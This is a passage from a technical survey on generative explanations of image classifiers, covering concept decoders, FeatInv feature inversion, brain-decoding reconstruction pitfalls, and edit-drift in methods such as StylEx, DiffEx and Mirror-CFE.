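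A decoder can produce a closer likeness without a separate channel. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) gives the decoder a whole vector for each concept, multiplied by the concept's predicted strength. A concept with zero strength contributes nothing, and no detail can bypass the concepts. However, each vector can still hold more information than its concept's name suggests.

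### Concepts that change two attributes

Like the concept that changed both squints and beards, another face concept changed smiles and long hair together when Parekh and colleagues used an older generator, ProgressiveGAN. Replacing StyleGAN2 with ProgressiveGAN raised the faithfulness score on faces from 0.171 to 0.37 and consistency from 85.5% to 93.8%, but worsened LPIPS from 0.405 to 0.453. Parekh and colleagues think the high scores may result from the stronger changes ProgressiveGAN makes to the image.

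Both scores have a serious weakness, because a generator can raise them while making it harder to tell what the concept encodes. For example, a generator that changes the hair whenever it changes the smile gives the classifier more to respond to and makes the two groups of images easier to separate.

Parekh and colleagues tried a more specific test on birds. They trained another network to recognise 312 annotated bird attributes and counted how often turning a concept up raised the probability of each attribute. A concept's score is the share of images in which the probability of its most consistent attribute rises by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, VisCoIN averaged 64.4% and FLINT 39.6%.

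The score counts only the best attribute, so a concept that reliably changes ten attributes scores no lower than one that changes only one. It would be more useful to report how many attributes change, and whether changing each one alone in a photograph also changes the concept's activation.

### Is the trade-off general?

Likeness and faithfulness do not always move in opposite directions. In VisCoIN's other experiments, the relationship depends on what Parekh and colleagues changed:

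| Change | LPIPS | Faithfulness, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: γ from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.545 → 0.607 | 0.146 → 0.236 |
| Faces: StyleGAN2 to ProgressiveGAN | 0.405 → 0.453 | 0.171 → 0.37 |
| Birds: ResNet50 to ResNet101 | 0.545 → 0.542 | 0.146 → 0.202 |
| Birds: ResNet50 to the transformer ViT-B/16 | 0.545 → 0.582 | 0.146 → 0.081 |
| Birds: g trained on true labels instead of f's answers | 0.545 → 0.559 | 0.146 → 0.076 |

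In the last three rows, the system with the closer reconstructions also has the higher faithfulness score. So the trade-off arises when the training objective or the generator favours visible effects over likeness, and other improvements can increase both likeness and faithfulness. These are single figures for each setting, and scores from different classifiers are not strictly comparable.

Nobody appears to have repeated the γ experiment in another system that explains a classifier. The closest follow-up is *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), which adds a concept layer to a pretrained StyleGAN2 face generator. It tests two extra losses that train the system on edited concepts. Either loss alone made the edits more effective but lowered image quality. Using both made the edits more effective still, at about the same quality. The result supports a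 trade-off between control and appearance, but the paper measures appearance with FID, and its concepts steer a generator instead of explaining a classifier.

For activations, as opposed to images, a closer reconstruction does guarantee something. Kůr and colleagues prove that if a concept dictionary rebuilds a classifier's activations with error e, the error in the output is at most

L_g · e

where L_g is the largest factor by which the remaining layers can stretch a difference in the activations. Bhusal and colleagues argue that a small activation error gives no control over the predictions. That is slightly too strong for a classifier with fixed weights, because L_g is then a fixed number too.

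But the guarantee is loose. In tests on a ResNet50, Kůr and colleagues found that the actual output error was about a quarter of the limit when they rebuilt the activations just before the final layer, and about a tenth when they rebuilt them before averaging over positions. This was partly because most of the activation error fell in directions that hardly affect the output. A dictionary with a smaller total error can therefore have a larger output error, as ICE did in the comparison by Bhusal and colleagues. For whole images, L_g would have to cover every layer from the pixels onwards, and it would probably be too large to be useful, since invisible noise can change the predicted label.

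The same question applies to text explanations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examines systems in which one network describes a model's activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. Changing a claim in the text can change the rebuilt activation even if the model itself is not sensitive to what the claim describes. In one case, the reconstruction depended on the wording of a false claim.

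Researchers can also test concepts without generating an image. *Why Fake?* (2026), which studies detectors of manipulated images, changes the strengths of learned concepts inside the classifier. It combines the concepts of a source image and a target image, feeds the result into the remaining layers, and checks whether the prediction matches the target's. The generator's additions can't affect this test, so using it alongside VisCoIN's score would help show whether changing γ altered the concepts or only the pictures. It wouldn't show whether the picture of any one concept depicts the right property.

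## Is it enough that the network responds alike to both images?

A researcher can check whether a reconstruction still contains what the network responded to by running it through the network again. This re-encoding test measures output agreement and representation fidelity, the latter by comparing the new activations h̃ = f(x̃) with the photograph's activations h.

The re-encoding test suits an explanation better than pixel error does. Pixel error counts every difference between the two images, even in details that the network discarded and that no decoder could recover from the activations. The re-encoding test ignores those details, and it can also detect small changes that matter to the network. Turning a bird's red eye black adds only about 0.003 to the squared error, but if the classifier relies on the eye, the activations will change.

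The drawback is that the test detects only changes the network responds to, so the additions that pass most easily are the ones that have nothing to do with the network. Suppose the generator adds a ring to a bird's leg. If the network responds to rings, h̃ moves away from h and the score gets worse. If it doesn't, the score stays the same, and the viewer sees a ring that the network does not represent.

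### Different images that pass

All the images that produce the same activations pass the test equally well, however different they look to people. Many more images pass if a researcher compares only the predicted labels. ResNet50 averages its last 7 by 7 grid over all 49 cells, then multiplies the 2,048 averages by a matrix to get 1,000 label scores. Swapping the contents of two cells does not change the averages, so the label can stay the same even when the activations are completely rearranged. The matrix also has fewer outputs than inputs, so the averages can change in at least 1,048 independent directions, which span the matrix's null space, without affecting any score.

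Such changes can be meaningful to people. *Make it SING* constructs images that get the same scores from a network and uses vision-language models to describe how their content differs. It reports that ResNet50 leaks relevant semantic attributes into the null space, so two images can differ in a property that matters to a viewer and still get the same scores. DINO-ViT, a transformer trained without labels, does better.

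### How FeatInv draws a feature map

FeatInv, by Neukirch and colleagues, builds on MiniSD, a diffusion model that generates images of 256 by 256 pixels. They keep MiniSD frozen and attach a ControlNet, a trainable copy of parts of MiniSD that takes an extra input and adds its outputs to MiniSD's. The connecting layers start at zero, so before training the combined system behaves exactly like MiniSD.

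The extra input is the classifier's last grid of activations before averaging. For ResNet50, the system interpolates the grid from 7 by 7 to 32 by 32 cells, and a small convolutional network reduces the 2,048 numbers in each cell to 320. The ControlNet feeds the result into the diffusion model at several depths while the model removes noise over 50 steps. The text prompt is the same for every photograph and describes only a detailed, professional, high-quality image.

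Training uses the ordinary diffusion objective:

E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, h)‖²

Here ε is the noise added to a training photograph, x_t is the noisy photograph at step t, and ε_θ is the system's estimate of the noise. This formula doesn't involve running a generated picture through the classifier, so the re-encoding test is a more independent check on FeatInv than on VisCoIN, whose training rewards a matching label. Each classifier needs its own ControlNet, which takes 45 to 60 hours to train on two graphics processors.

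In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, Neukirch and colleagues reconstructed ten ImageNet validation photographs from each of 1,000 classes. They later extended the work considerably for publication in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The first version gives these results for ResNet50 and two more recent classifiers, the convolutional ConvNeXt and the transformer SwinV2:

| | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | SwinV2 |
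|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, full grid | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Same top label, full grid | 63% | 76% | 81% |
| Cosine similarity, averaged features | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Same top label, averaged features | 22% | 18% | 23% |
| Images from class names, correctly classified | 68% | 71% | 72% |

The cosine similarity compares the photograph and the reconstruction cell by cell:

s_i = h_i · h̃_i / ( ‖h_i‖ ‖h̃_i‖ )

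The table gives the median over cells. The alignment for the two newer networks is modest in absolute terms, although Neukirch and colleagues call it very good. At 0.61, the reconstruction's vector accounts for at most 0.61², or 37%, of the squared length of the photograph's vector, even after rescaling. For ResNet50 the figure is 16%. But pictures generated from averaged features reach an alignment of only 0.09 to 0.18, so those generated from the full grid carry a good deal of information about what was where in the photograph.

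The median can hide an important failure. Suppose a bird fills 10 of 49 cells, and the reconstruction matches the background with a cosine of 0.7 but gets the bird entirely wrong, with a cosine of 0. The median is still 0.7, so a researcher explaining the bird should report its cells separately. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of each vector, so the score stays the same if all the features in a cell are weaker in the reconstruction by the same proportion.

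### What a class name alone achieves

A reconstruction can get the same label as the photograph by showing the right class, even if it preserves little else about the photograph. SwinV2 gives both images the same top label, out of 1,000 possible labels, in 81% of cases. But Neukirch and colleagues also had MiniSD generate ten images per class from text alone, using prompts that named the class and a broader category, such as "tench" and "cyprinid". These images contain no information about any particular photograph, and SwinV2 still classified 72% of them correctly.

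ResNet50 did better on the images from class names (68%) than on the reconstructions from its own activations (63%). With 10,000 images in each group, a five-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The two measures differ slightly. The control images, generated from class names, are scored against the class in the prompt, while a reconstruction is scored against the label the network gave the photograph, even if that label was wrong. The control images may have had the easier task, because an image generated from a class name is likely to be a typical example, whereas some photographs are so ambiguous that a small change alters the network's label. Even so, the control images show that a picture can get the right label without reproducing anything else about the photograph.

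*Phantom Evidence* offers a way to judge how much such a result is worth. Let T mean that a picture carries information derived from its own target, and C that it passes some test. Passing is strong evidence for T only if this ratio is large:

Pr(C | T) / Pr(C | ¬T)

Dividing the match rate of the reconstructions by that of the class-name images gives a rough estimate of the ratio, about 1.1 for SwinV2 and ConvNeXt and 0.9 for ResNet50. A ratio of 1 would mean that the result is no evidence. The paper also considers a test in which a reconstruction is used to pick out its original from 100 candidates. If this works for about 90% of genuine reconstructions and 1% of spurious ones, the ratio is about 90.

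A closer control for FeatInv would be to generate images with the network's predicted label for each photograph in the prompt, and score them in the same way as the reconstructions. The cosine similarity of these images would also show how much of the 0.57 for SwinV2 comes from the class alone.

### Pictures from one network, labels from another

Neukirch and colleagues also showed each classifier the pictures generated from the other two. The top labels matched in these proportions:

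| Features came from | ResNet50's label matched | ConvNeXt's label matched | SwinV2's label matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| ConvNeXt | 72% | 76% | 80% |
| SwinV2 | 77% | 79% | 81% |

ResNet50's label matched in 77% of cases for pictures decoded from SwinV2's features, compared with 63% for pictures decoded from its own. ConvNeXt's label also matched slightly more often for SwinV2's pictures than for its own. On average, a classifier's label matched in 73.3% of cases for pictures decoded from its own features and in 72.2% for pictures decoded from another network's.

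Neukirch and colleagues see this transfer as a sign of robustness. It does make one kind of failure less likely, because pictures that got their labels through invisible noise affecting only one classifier would probably not work so well on the others.

But the transfer also means that the matching labels come almost entirely from content that is not specific to the network being explained. The pictures could be good copies of the photographs, which any competent classifier would label much like the originals, or they could be typical examples of the right class, which would also transfer. SwinV2's advantage fits the first explanation, since its pictures may be closer copies. Neither explanation requires the picture to show what distinguishes one network's features from another's.

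Photographs that the classifiers label differently could help show whether a decoded picture is a good copy of the photograph or a typical example of the predicted class. Suppose ResNet50 labels a bird a junco and SwinV2 labels it a bunting. If the picture decoded from ResNet50 is a good copy, each classifier should give it the same label it gave the photograph. If the picture shows a typical junco, both should label it a junco. Averages over all photographs hide this difference because the classifiers agree on most of them.

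In the table, pictures that MiniSD draws from SwinV2's features match ResNet50's label more often than those it draws from ResNet50's own features. MiniSD can evidently draw better pictures for ResNet50, so the limit must lie in ResNet50's features or in their translation.

### Is the difference due to the network or the decoder?

Neukirch and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the feature spaces. The reconstructions from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 resembled the photographs in colour and fine detail, although neither network was trained to reconstruct images. Those from ResNet50 usually kept the content and its position but were less accurate in colour and texture. *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders* relies on similar reasoning. It ranks encoders such as SigLIP and SAM by how well a small decoder can reconstruct images from their features, as a proxy for how much information those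 features retain.

In FeatInv, Neukirch and colleagues also tested SwinV2 with a translator that uses attention instead of interpolation and convolution. The network, its activations and the diffusion model stayed the same, but the cosine similarity fell from 0.57 to 0.37, below ResNet50's 0.40, and the label match fell from 81% to 55%. If they had tried only this translator, SwinV2 might have appeared to retain less information than ResNet50.

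Resolution may also contribute. SwinV2 takes larger input images than ResNet50 and produces a finer final grid, so its translator interpolates less. *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders* found consistently better reconstructions at higher spatial resolution. A low score in the re-encoding test is therefore weak evidence that a network discarded information.

### Averaged features and the earlier diffusion decoder

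The closest predecessor that Neukirch and colleagues name is a diffusion decoder by Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, from *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2022). It also turned a network's features into images, but it used pooled features, which average each channel over the whole image. Neukirch and colleagues argue that pooled features are too coarse because averaging discards where things were in the image.

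One test of this used versions of FeatInv trained on averaged features, with the same vector copied into every cell. The pictures often had roughly the right content but the wrong composition, and their top label matched the original's in only 18% to 23% of cases.

Losing the positions cannot explain those low matches. All three classifiers compute their labels from the averaged features, so the vector that this decoder receives fully determines the label, and the decoder failed to use that information. A researcher could pass that vector through the classifier's final layer, put the resulting label into MiniSD's prompt, and probably match it far more often, since images generated from class names alone were right in about 70% of cases. The comparison uses FeatInv's pipeline throughout, so it is weak evidence of how well the 2022 decoder worked.

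This result also shows that a failed re-encoding test can mislead. A researcher who knew only that the pictures got the wrong labels might conclude that averaging removes the information needed for classification, which it cannot do here.

### What text adds

A text prompt can supply content that the features lack. The strength of its influence depends on the guidance scale s, which in the usual method exaggerates the difference between the model's noise estimates with and without the prompt:

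ε̂ = ε_without + s (ε_with − ε_without)

Neukirch and colleagues used guidance scales of 1.75 for the full grid and 8 for averaged features because these gave the best FID. The model needed strong guidance to produce natural-looking images from averaged features, but with the full grid, strong guidance oversaturated the colours and distorted the shapes. So when the features determined less of the image, the model relied more on the text prompt, even though the prompt only described a good photograph.

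A prompt that describes the particular photograph is a bigger problem. If the prompt mentions a blue bird on a branch, the picture will probably show one whether or not the features encode it, and the picture will score better on the re-encoding test as a result. A description would be useful to someone trying to recover a private image. *Unlocking Visual Secrets* (Zhang et al., 2025) studies feature inversion with diffusion models for its privacy implications and reports better reconstructions than earlier methods. But anyone using the picture to explain a feature has to find out which details came from the description, for example by generating a second picture from the same prompt and another photograph's activations.

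### Giving the generator the right answer

The problem of text has received more attention in brain decoding. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues examine StableDiffusionReconstruction, by Takagi and Nishimoto, and Brain-Diffuser, by Ozcelik and VanRullen. Both systems predict features from brain scans and pass them to a text-to-image diffusion model. They use features from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with texts.

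Both systems failed the recovery check, in which the generator receives the photograph's true features. An older method, iCNN, passed it. iCNN searches for an image whose VGG19 features match the target.

Shirakawa and colleagues also tested Brain-Diffuser's components separately. Brain-Diffuser first generates a rough image from the features of a variational autoencoder, then refines it with a diffusion model guided by CLIP features. The true autoencoder features alone produced images very similar to the photographs, but passing the true CLIP features through the diffusion model produced images that deviated substantially from them. The CLIP features were therefore not sufficient to preserve the likeness available in the first stage.

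Shirakawa and colleagues suggest treating such pictures as visualisations of decoded meaning instead of reconstructions. The same distinction applies to explanations of a classifier. If a generator cannot reproduce the photograph even when its input is correct, its picture may still illustrate the kind of thing the network recognised, but readers should not take its colours, shapes or background as evidence about the features.

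They also ran the recovery check on the layers of VGG19. Searching over pixels produced reasonably recognisable images up to about the 11th of 19 layers. The search succeeded up to the 13th layer with a weak prior, and up to the 15th with a generator trained on natural images. They conclude that much pixel-level information survives to high layers. That is probably right, since the prior contains no information about the particular photograph. However, the network was the same in all three cases, so the layer at which recovery fails depends partly on the prior.

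### When the test images resemble the training images

Both text-guided systems had impressive results on the Natural Scene Dataset, a large collection of brain scans of people looking at photographs. Shirakawa and colleagues found that the dataset's images form only about 40 clusters, and that a single word such as "giraffe" or "tennis" can describe each one. The training and test images overlap heavily. For many test images, DreamSim found training images with much the same content and layout.

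The same systems did much worse on Deeprecon, a dataset designed to keep training and test categories separate. Their pictures still looked realistic, but when people had looked at simple geometric shapes, the pictures bore little relation to those shapes. The older iCNN worked on both datasets.

In another experiment, Shirakawa and colleagues removed one cluster at a time from the training data and tested the system on it. The predicted CLIP features moved towards other clusters, and for many clusters the system never identified the correct one. The researchers describe the translator as mainly a classifier, and say the diffusion model then generates a convincing example of the chosen category.

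The mathematics of a linear translator explains why. Its prediction for a new brain scan is always a weighted sum of the features in the training set:

ŷ = Σ mᵢ yᵢ

where yᵢ are the features of the training images and the weights mᵢ depend on the scan. If the training features lie in a few tight clusters, every prediction stays in the small space that those clusters span. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. It also helps explain why keeping the best of several draws can give convincing pictures even from randomised brain data. The translator can only produce mixtures of familiar features, so one of five pictures, the number from which Takagi and Nishimoto had chosen in their original study, may well resemble the target.

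The collapse is probably less severe for classifiers. One participant's training set contained 8,859 brain samples, whereas a researcher can compute noise-free activations for over a million photographs. But Neukirch and colleagues trained and tested FeatInv on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, so their main results don't show whether the translator works for anything else. They also tried pictures from a collection with a different artistic style. The reconstructions kept the content quite well but matched the originals' style less closely than reconstructions of ordinary photographs did. ConvNeXt may discard style, or a decoder trained on photographs may be unable to reproduce it. Training a ControlNet without certain classes and testing it on them would give firmer evidence.

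### Identification that the class cannot solve

Brain decoding studies often report pairwise identification. The researcher compares a reconstruction's features with those of its own original and one other test image, and counts how often the original is closer. Shirakawa and colleagues calculate what a system scores if it cannot tell images within a category apart. For k equally common categories,

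Acc = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q

where q is its accuracy when the two images come from different categories. With only two categories and q = 1, the accuracy is already 75%. With 40 categories, roughly the number of clusters in the Natural Scene Dataset, it is 98.75%. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet it would be 99.95%, although the system would know nothing about any photograph except its class.

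They therefore used a harder test, in which the predicted features had to be closer to the true features of the test image than to those of any of the 8,859 training images. Brain-Diffuser's predicted CLIP features almost never passed, while the VGG19 features that iCNN uses did moderately well. *Seeing Without Seeing* warns more generally that a typical image of the right class can score well on feature and CLIP metrics, and that knowing the class can be enough to identify an image among images from other categories.

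When the network being explained is a classifier, the re-encoding test is more informative if all the candidate images come from one class. A researcher could take 50 photographs that the network labels as indigo buntings, reconstruct one of them, and check whether the reconstruction's activations are closest to those of its original. Guessing would be right 2% of the time, and knowing the class would not help. The comparison should use the full grid of activations, because all the candidates have the same predicted label. Running the same test on shuffled activations would show any advantage that comes from the generator or the choice of photographs.

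Even an excellent result would show only that the picture carries information specific to the photograph, not which parts of the picture the feature depends on.

### Following the computation on the original

*From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) argues that matching the target activations is the wrong goal, because a search for a preimage (any input that produces a given output) ignores how the network arrived at those activations. According to the paper, a different prior or a better decoder will not fix this. Its method instead specifies the original image, the layer, and the selected channels and positions, then traces the chosen feature back through the network's local behaviour on that image.

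A small change u to an image x changes the activations by approximately Ju, where J is the matrix of derivatives at x. In the two-pixel example, the network's output depends only on the first pixel, so J = (1, 0). Multiplying the activation by Jᵀ correctly gives a picture with a signal only in the first pixel.

The result also depends on how the method measures size in the space of images. The paper shows that, under a linear-Gaussian model, measures based on covariances turn its method into Wiener inversion, the best linear estimate of the input from a noisy output. If the covariance comes from the training images, correlations in the data can reappear in the result. In the two-pixel data, each pixel has a variance of 0.25 and their covariance is 0.20, so a change of 1 in the first pixel would come with an estimated change of 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8 in the second. This is a sensible guess about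 the image, but it would again make the second pixel appear to be part of the feature.

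## How can a concept edit be tied back to the original image?

Whether a concept edit seems to brighten or darken a photograph can depend on which picture the viewer compares it with. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.80 in the photograph, 0.60 in the unedited reconstruction and 0.65 in the edited picture. Compared with the photograph, the edit seems to have darkened the pixel by 0.15. But drift had already darkened it by 0.20, and the edit then brightened it by 0.05:

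x′ − x = (x̃ − x) + (x′ − x̃)

−0.15 = −0.20 + 0.05

where x′ is the edited picture. Drift is often much the larger of the two, as it is in the bird pictures by Parekh and colleagues when an edit changes only the colour of the eye.

Only the second difference, x′ − x̃, is due to the concept, and it is a difference between two generated pictures. To connect it with the photograph, researchers either subtract the drift or try to prevent it.

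### Using the same random seed

FeatInv-Viz, the method that Neukirch and colleagues use to visualise concepts, subtracts the drift. It splits the classifier's feature map into one part for each concept and a remainder that no concept covers. After generating one picture from the original map and one with the chosen concept cut to a quarter, both from the same starting noise, the method computes at each pixel

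Δ = √[ Σ (x̃ⱼ − x′ⱼ)² ]

where the sum runs over red, green and blue. It repeats this with five seeds and keeps the median Δ at each pixel. For display, Neukirch and colleagues normalise the map and mask everything below 0.33.

A chance difference has to appear in at least three of the five pairs to remain after taking the median. The median can also remove real effects. If lowering a concept removes a leaf from a different branch each time, there may be no pixel that changes in three pairs. A pixel that changes in 40% of pairs has only about a 32% chance of appearing on the map.

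Only the features differ between the two runs, so Neukirch and colleagues are right that the change to the features causes all the differences within a pair. But fixing the seed does not remove the influence of the generator prior, as the two-pixel example showed.

The map also leaves out some of what the pairs show. Δ has no sign, so a pixel that brightens by 0.05 looks the same as one that darkens by 0.05. If the normalisation scales each map to its own maximum, a concept with almost no effect can look as vivid as a strong one. The map has the layout of the reconstructions, so if the reconstructed bird is slightly too far left, a map laid over the photograph marks the wrong place.

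A control would help with the weak concepts. The researcher could change the feature map by the same amount in a random direction and make a second map of the resulting changes in the picture. Small differences can grow over the 50 denoising steps, so part of the picture may change whatever the direction, and the second map would show how much.

### Adding the difference to the photograph

A researcher can also transfer the edit to the photograph by adding the difference between the two generated pictures:

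x + (x′ − x̃)

For the single pixel, this gives 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.85. The result keeps all the fine detail of the photograph, and an edit that does nothing leaves the photograph unchanged.

This residual correction works for small changes of colour or brightness when the reconstruction lines up with the photograph. It fails when the edit replaces one thing with another. Suppose a branch has a brightness of 0.30 in the photograph and 0.40 in the reconstruction, and the edit replaces it with sky of brightness 0.90. Adding the difference of 0.50 to the photograph gives 0.80, which leaves a faint branch against the 0.90 sky, and a viewer might conclude that the concept only fades branches. If the reconstruction has shifted by a few pixels, the correction puts the bird's new eye colour beside its eye.

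The corrected picture also hides the drift completely. It looks as sharp as the photograph even if the network kept little of the detail, so the plain reconstruction should still appear next to it.

Residual correction does make a useful test possible. The researcher can run the corrected photograph through the explained network and check whether the concept's activation moves as intended:

a(x + x′ − x̃) − a(x)

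If the activation falls in the edited picture but not in the corrected photograph, the effect may depend on something drift introduced, or the correction may have damaged the image. Even if the activation falls in both, the test doesn't show which of the changed pixels caused the drop.

### Storing the detail in the noise

Diffusion autoencoders, which rebuild an image from a latent code and a noise input, can reduce the drift itself. Random noise makes the details vary, so the researcher uses DDIM inversion, which runs the generation backwards from the original image, to find the noise that reproduces it. The researcher then edits the image by changing the latent code and keeping that noise.

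Information stored in the noise bypasses the concept, much like the information in VisCoIN's helper code. For instance, if the noise holds the fine barring on a bird's feathers, editing the concept may leave the barring unchanged even though the concept responds to it.

Khungurn and colleagues prefer autoencoders that reconstruct well without inversion, because their latent codes must contain more of the image. They explain that a code can end up nearly empty because the decoder also receives a noisy copy of the image during training. When there is little noise, the copy already shows almost everything, so the decoder gains little from using the code. In their method, the decoder receives pure noise for the first quarter of training, so it has to learn to rely on the code before it receives any noisy copies.

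For an explanation, it makes sense to report the reconstruction error once with the inverted noise and once with random noise. The difference shows how much of the likeness comes from the inverted noise rather than the latent code. Combining one bird's latent code with another's inverted noise would show what kind of detail the noise carries.

### StylEx and classifier-guided edits

In *Explaining in Style*, Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) try to make sure that the generator can draw the properties a classifier uses. A GAN trained on retinal photographs, for example, may not draw the signs of a particular disease, so their system, StylEx, includes the classifier in the GAN's training.

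An encoder E computes a latent vector from the photograph, and the system appends the classifier's output C(x). From the two together it computes the style coordinates, the numbers that control a StyleGAN2 picture. The training loss rewards realism, likeness to the photograph in pixels, LPIPS and encoder output, and agreement between the classifier's outputs, measured by

KL( C(x̃) ‖ C(x) )

VisCoIN's reconstruction-classification loss serves the same purpose.

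After training, a procedure named AttFind searches for the coordinates that matter. To explain the label "dog", for instance, it takes images that the classifier does not label as dogs and does the following:

1. It moves every style coordinate up and down in every image and records the change in the classifier's score for "dog".
2. It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
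3. It sets aside the images in which that change alone raised the score by more than a threshold.
4. It repeats the search on the remaining images until none are left or it has found enough attributes.

For a classifier of cats and dogs, the selected coordinates changed attributes such as the shape of the eyes, whether the mouth was open, and whether the ears were pointed or dropped. StylEx changes these attributes one at a time, or in a small set if no single change flips the label, whereas some earlier GAN-based explanations, such as GANalyze, changed all the relevant attributes at once.

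Drift between the photograph and its reconstruction affects the scores as well as the pictures. Suppose the score for "dog" is 0.30 for the photograph, 0.20 for the reconstruction and 0.35 for the edited picture. The edit raised the score by 0.15, but comparing the edited picture with the photograph shows a rise of only 0.05. The KL term keeps this drift small but doesn't remove it.

AttFind measures the effect of everything a coordinate changes. If one coordinate makes the ears droop and also darkens the fur, the score may rise because of the fur while the viewer notices the ears.

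### Edits of cell images

*DiffEx* (Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to diffusion autoencoders to explain classifiers that distinguish drug-treated cells from untreated ones, where the differences can be too subtle for people to see. As in StylEx, the generator receives the classifier's score and the encoder's code, and a KL term keeps the reconstruction's score close to the original image's.

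DiffEx then learns a set of directions in the combined code. Training favors directions whose effects are similar across images and different from those of the other directions. A ranking step much like AttFind keeps the directions that change the classifier's score most. The inverted noise stays fixed during an edit.

The table compares the unedited reconstructions with the edited pictures. An SSIM of 1 means an exact match with the original.

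| Images | MSE, reconstruction | SSIM, reconstruction | Label accuracy, reconstruction | SSIM, edited picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.0004 | 1.0 | 99.5% | 0.67 |
| Breast cancer cells | 0.0007 | 0.99 | 100% | 0.22 |
| HeLa cells | 0.0003 | 1.0 | 95% | 0.69 |

There is hardly any drift, so almost all of the change in the last column comes from the edits. The edits to the breast cancer cells left little of the original structure. One direction removed the cytoplasm and most of the cells, leaving a single nucleus in the middle of the image. This may represent the treatment fairly, since the drug kills cells, but it doesn't show what would have happened to the cells in the photograph. A close initial reconstruction therefore doesn't keep a large edit close to the original.

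Bourou and colleagues take the high label accuracy as a sign that the reconstructions contain no adversarial artefacts, meaning changes that people cannot see but that alter the label. This evidence is weak because training rewarded the generator for matching the classifier's output, and adding such artefacts is one way to match it.

Measurements on real images are better evidence. The drug given to the HeLa cells scatters the Golgi apparatus, a structure inside the cell. Edits towards "treated" scattered it, and the reverse edits gathered it together. Bourou and colleagues then measured the area of the Golgi apparatus in real images and found that it differed between treated and untreated cells, so the difference is not an artifact of the generator. This doesn't show that the classifier relies on the difference, because it could use something else that the drug changes at the same time.

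The design of DiffEx makes it harder to tell whether an edit shows what the classifier uses. The code that the directions change includes the classifier's score, so a direction may simply raise the score. The generator would then draw typical treated cells, including any effects of the drug that the classifier ignores.

Bourou and colleagues also compared DiffEx with GCD, another method that searches a diffusion autoencoder for directions. On faces, DiffEx's edits stayed closer to the original images (an SSIM of 0.67 against 0.55) and mostly shortened the hair, while GCD's edits changed several attributes together. But GCD also changed the classifier's output more, so some of DiffEx's advantage may come from milder edits. It would be fairer to compare them at the same change in output. On the cell images, GCD found no explanation.

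### Edits in the classifier's own features

Chowdhury and colleagues object that many generative explanations rely on an extra encoder whose code has no fixed relation to the classifier's boundaries between labels. Their method, Mirror-CFE, edits the classifier's final features instead. For two labels, let w and b be the differences between the labels' weights and biases. The edit moves the features h straight towards the boundary:

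h_k = h − 2k (w·h + b) w / ‖w‖²

The score difference between the labels is then

w·h_k + b = (1 − 2k)(w·h + b)

At k = 0 the features are unchanged. At k = 0.5 they lie on the boundary and the two labels are equally likely, and at k = 1 the labels' probabilities are swapped. The researcher can therefore choose the confidence in advance and generate a series of images at different values of k.

The features that the generator also receives from earlier layers bypass this edit. With plain connections from those layers, the picture hardly changed when the final features did. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore added a module that adjusts the earlier features to match the edit, and a mask M that limits where it acts:

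features passed on = (1 − M) × original features + M × adjusted features

The mask covers the areas that a heatmap marks as important for either label, and it grows with k. Edits made without the mask altered the whole image, while masked edits opened or closed the mouth and kept the face's identity.

Outside the mask, the generator still receives the photograph's own features, much like residual correction in feature space. The mask keeps the background unchanged, so an unchanged background is not evidence that the classifier ignores it. If the heatmap left out a region that matters, the edit will probably leave it out too.

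To detect adversarial artefacts, Chowdhury and colleagues blur each edited picture and check whether it still gets the intended label. Blurring should destroy invisible noise but preserve visible changes. These are the shares of pictures with the intended label before and after blurring:

| Method | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% → 74% | 100% → 88% | 99% → 99% |
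| ExpGAN | 100% → 61% | 99% → 82% | 60% → 50% |
| C3LT | 100% → 79% | 100% → 87% | 99% → 99% |
| Mirror-CFE, just past the boundary | 100% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 99% → 99% |

Mirror-CFE does best on the blur test, but failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a picture can pass and still be adversarial. In both collections, 99% of Mirror-CFE's pictures kept their label after blurring. Yet Chowdhury and colleagues describe several of their own displayed pictures from just past the boundary as adversarial, including two of the three clothing examples and the blood cell. They also describe PGD's pictures as overlaid with noise, although 99% of its blood cell pictures kept their label.

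Their measure of closeness compares the edited picture with the photograph, so it includes both drift and the edit. For clothing, the average distance was 0.12 just past the boundary and 0.25 at k = 1. The increase of 0.13 must come from the longer edit, but part of the initial 0.12 may be drift.

### Starting from the photograph

Another approach is to change the photograph directly. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) adapts activation maximisation so that the search starts from the photograph instead of noise. The image is therefore identical to the photograph at first and can drift from it only as the search proceeds.

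The method's combination of image parameterisation, random transformations during the search, and regularisation makes the results look natural and keeps them similar to the photograph. The paper also presents a check that the network processes the changed image along a natural circuit of units and connections that ordinary images also use. This matters because invisible noise could excite the same feature by another route. Even so, the changed image shows one way to excite the feature more strongly, and there may be others.

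A diffusion model can start from the photograph as well. One way is to add some noise to it,

x_t = α x + σ ε, with α² + σ² = 1

and then remove the noise while the classifier's gradient steers the picture towards another label. With little noise, the picture has to stay close to the photograph. With more, the edit can be larger, but the model also has to redraw more of the background. Some drift therefore returns, and the right comparison is a second run from the same noisy image without the classifier's steering.

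Bourou and colleagues favour diffusion models partly because they train more stably than GANs. But Chowdhury and colleagues argue that such methods focus on realism and often produce explanations that don't match the classifier's decision logic.

### When a necktie brings a moustache

Even without drift, an edit can change more than the researcher intended. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) added the concept "necktie" to photographs of faces by changing the latent code of a diffusion autoencoder. The edits produced neckties but also moustaches and eyeglasses.

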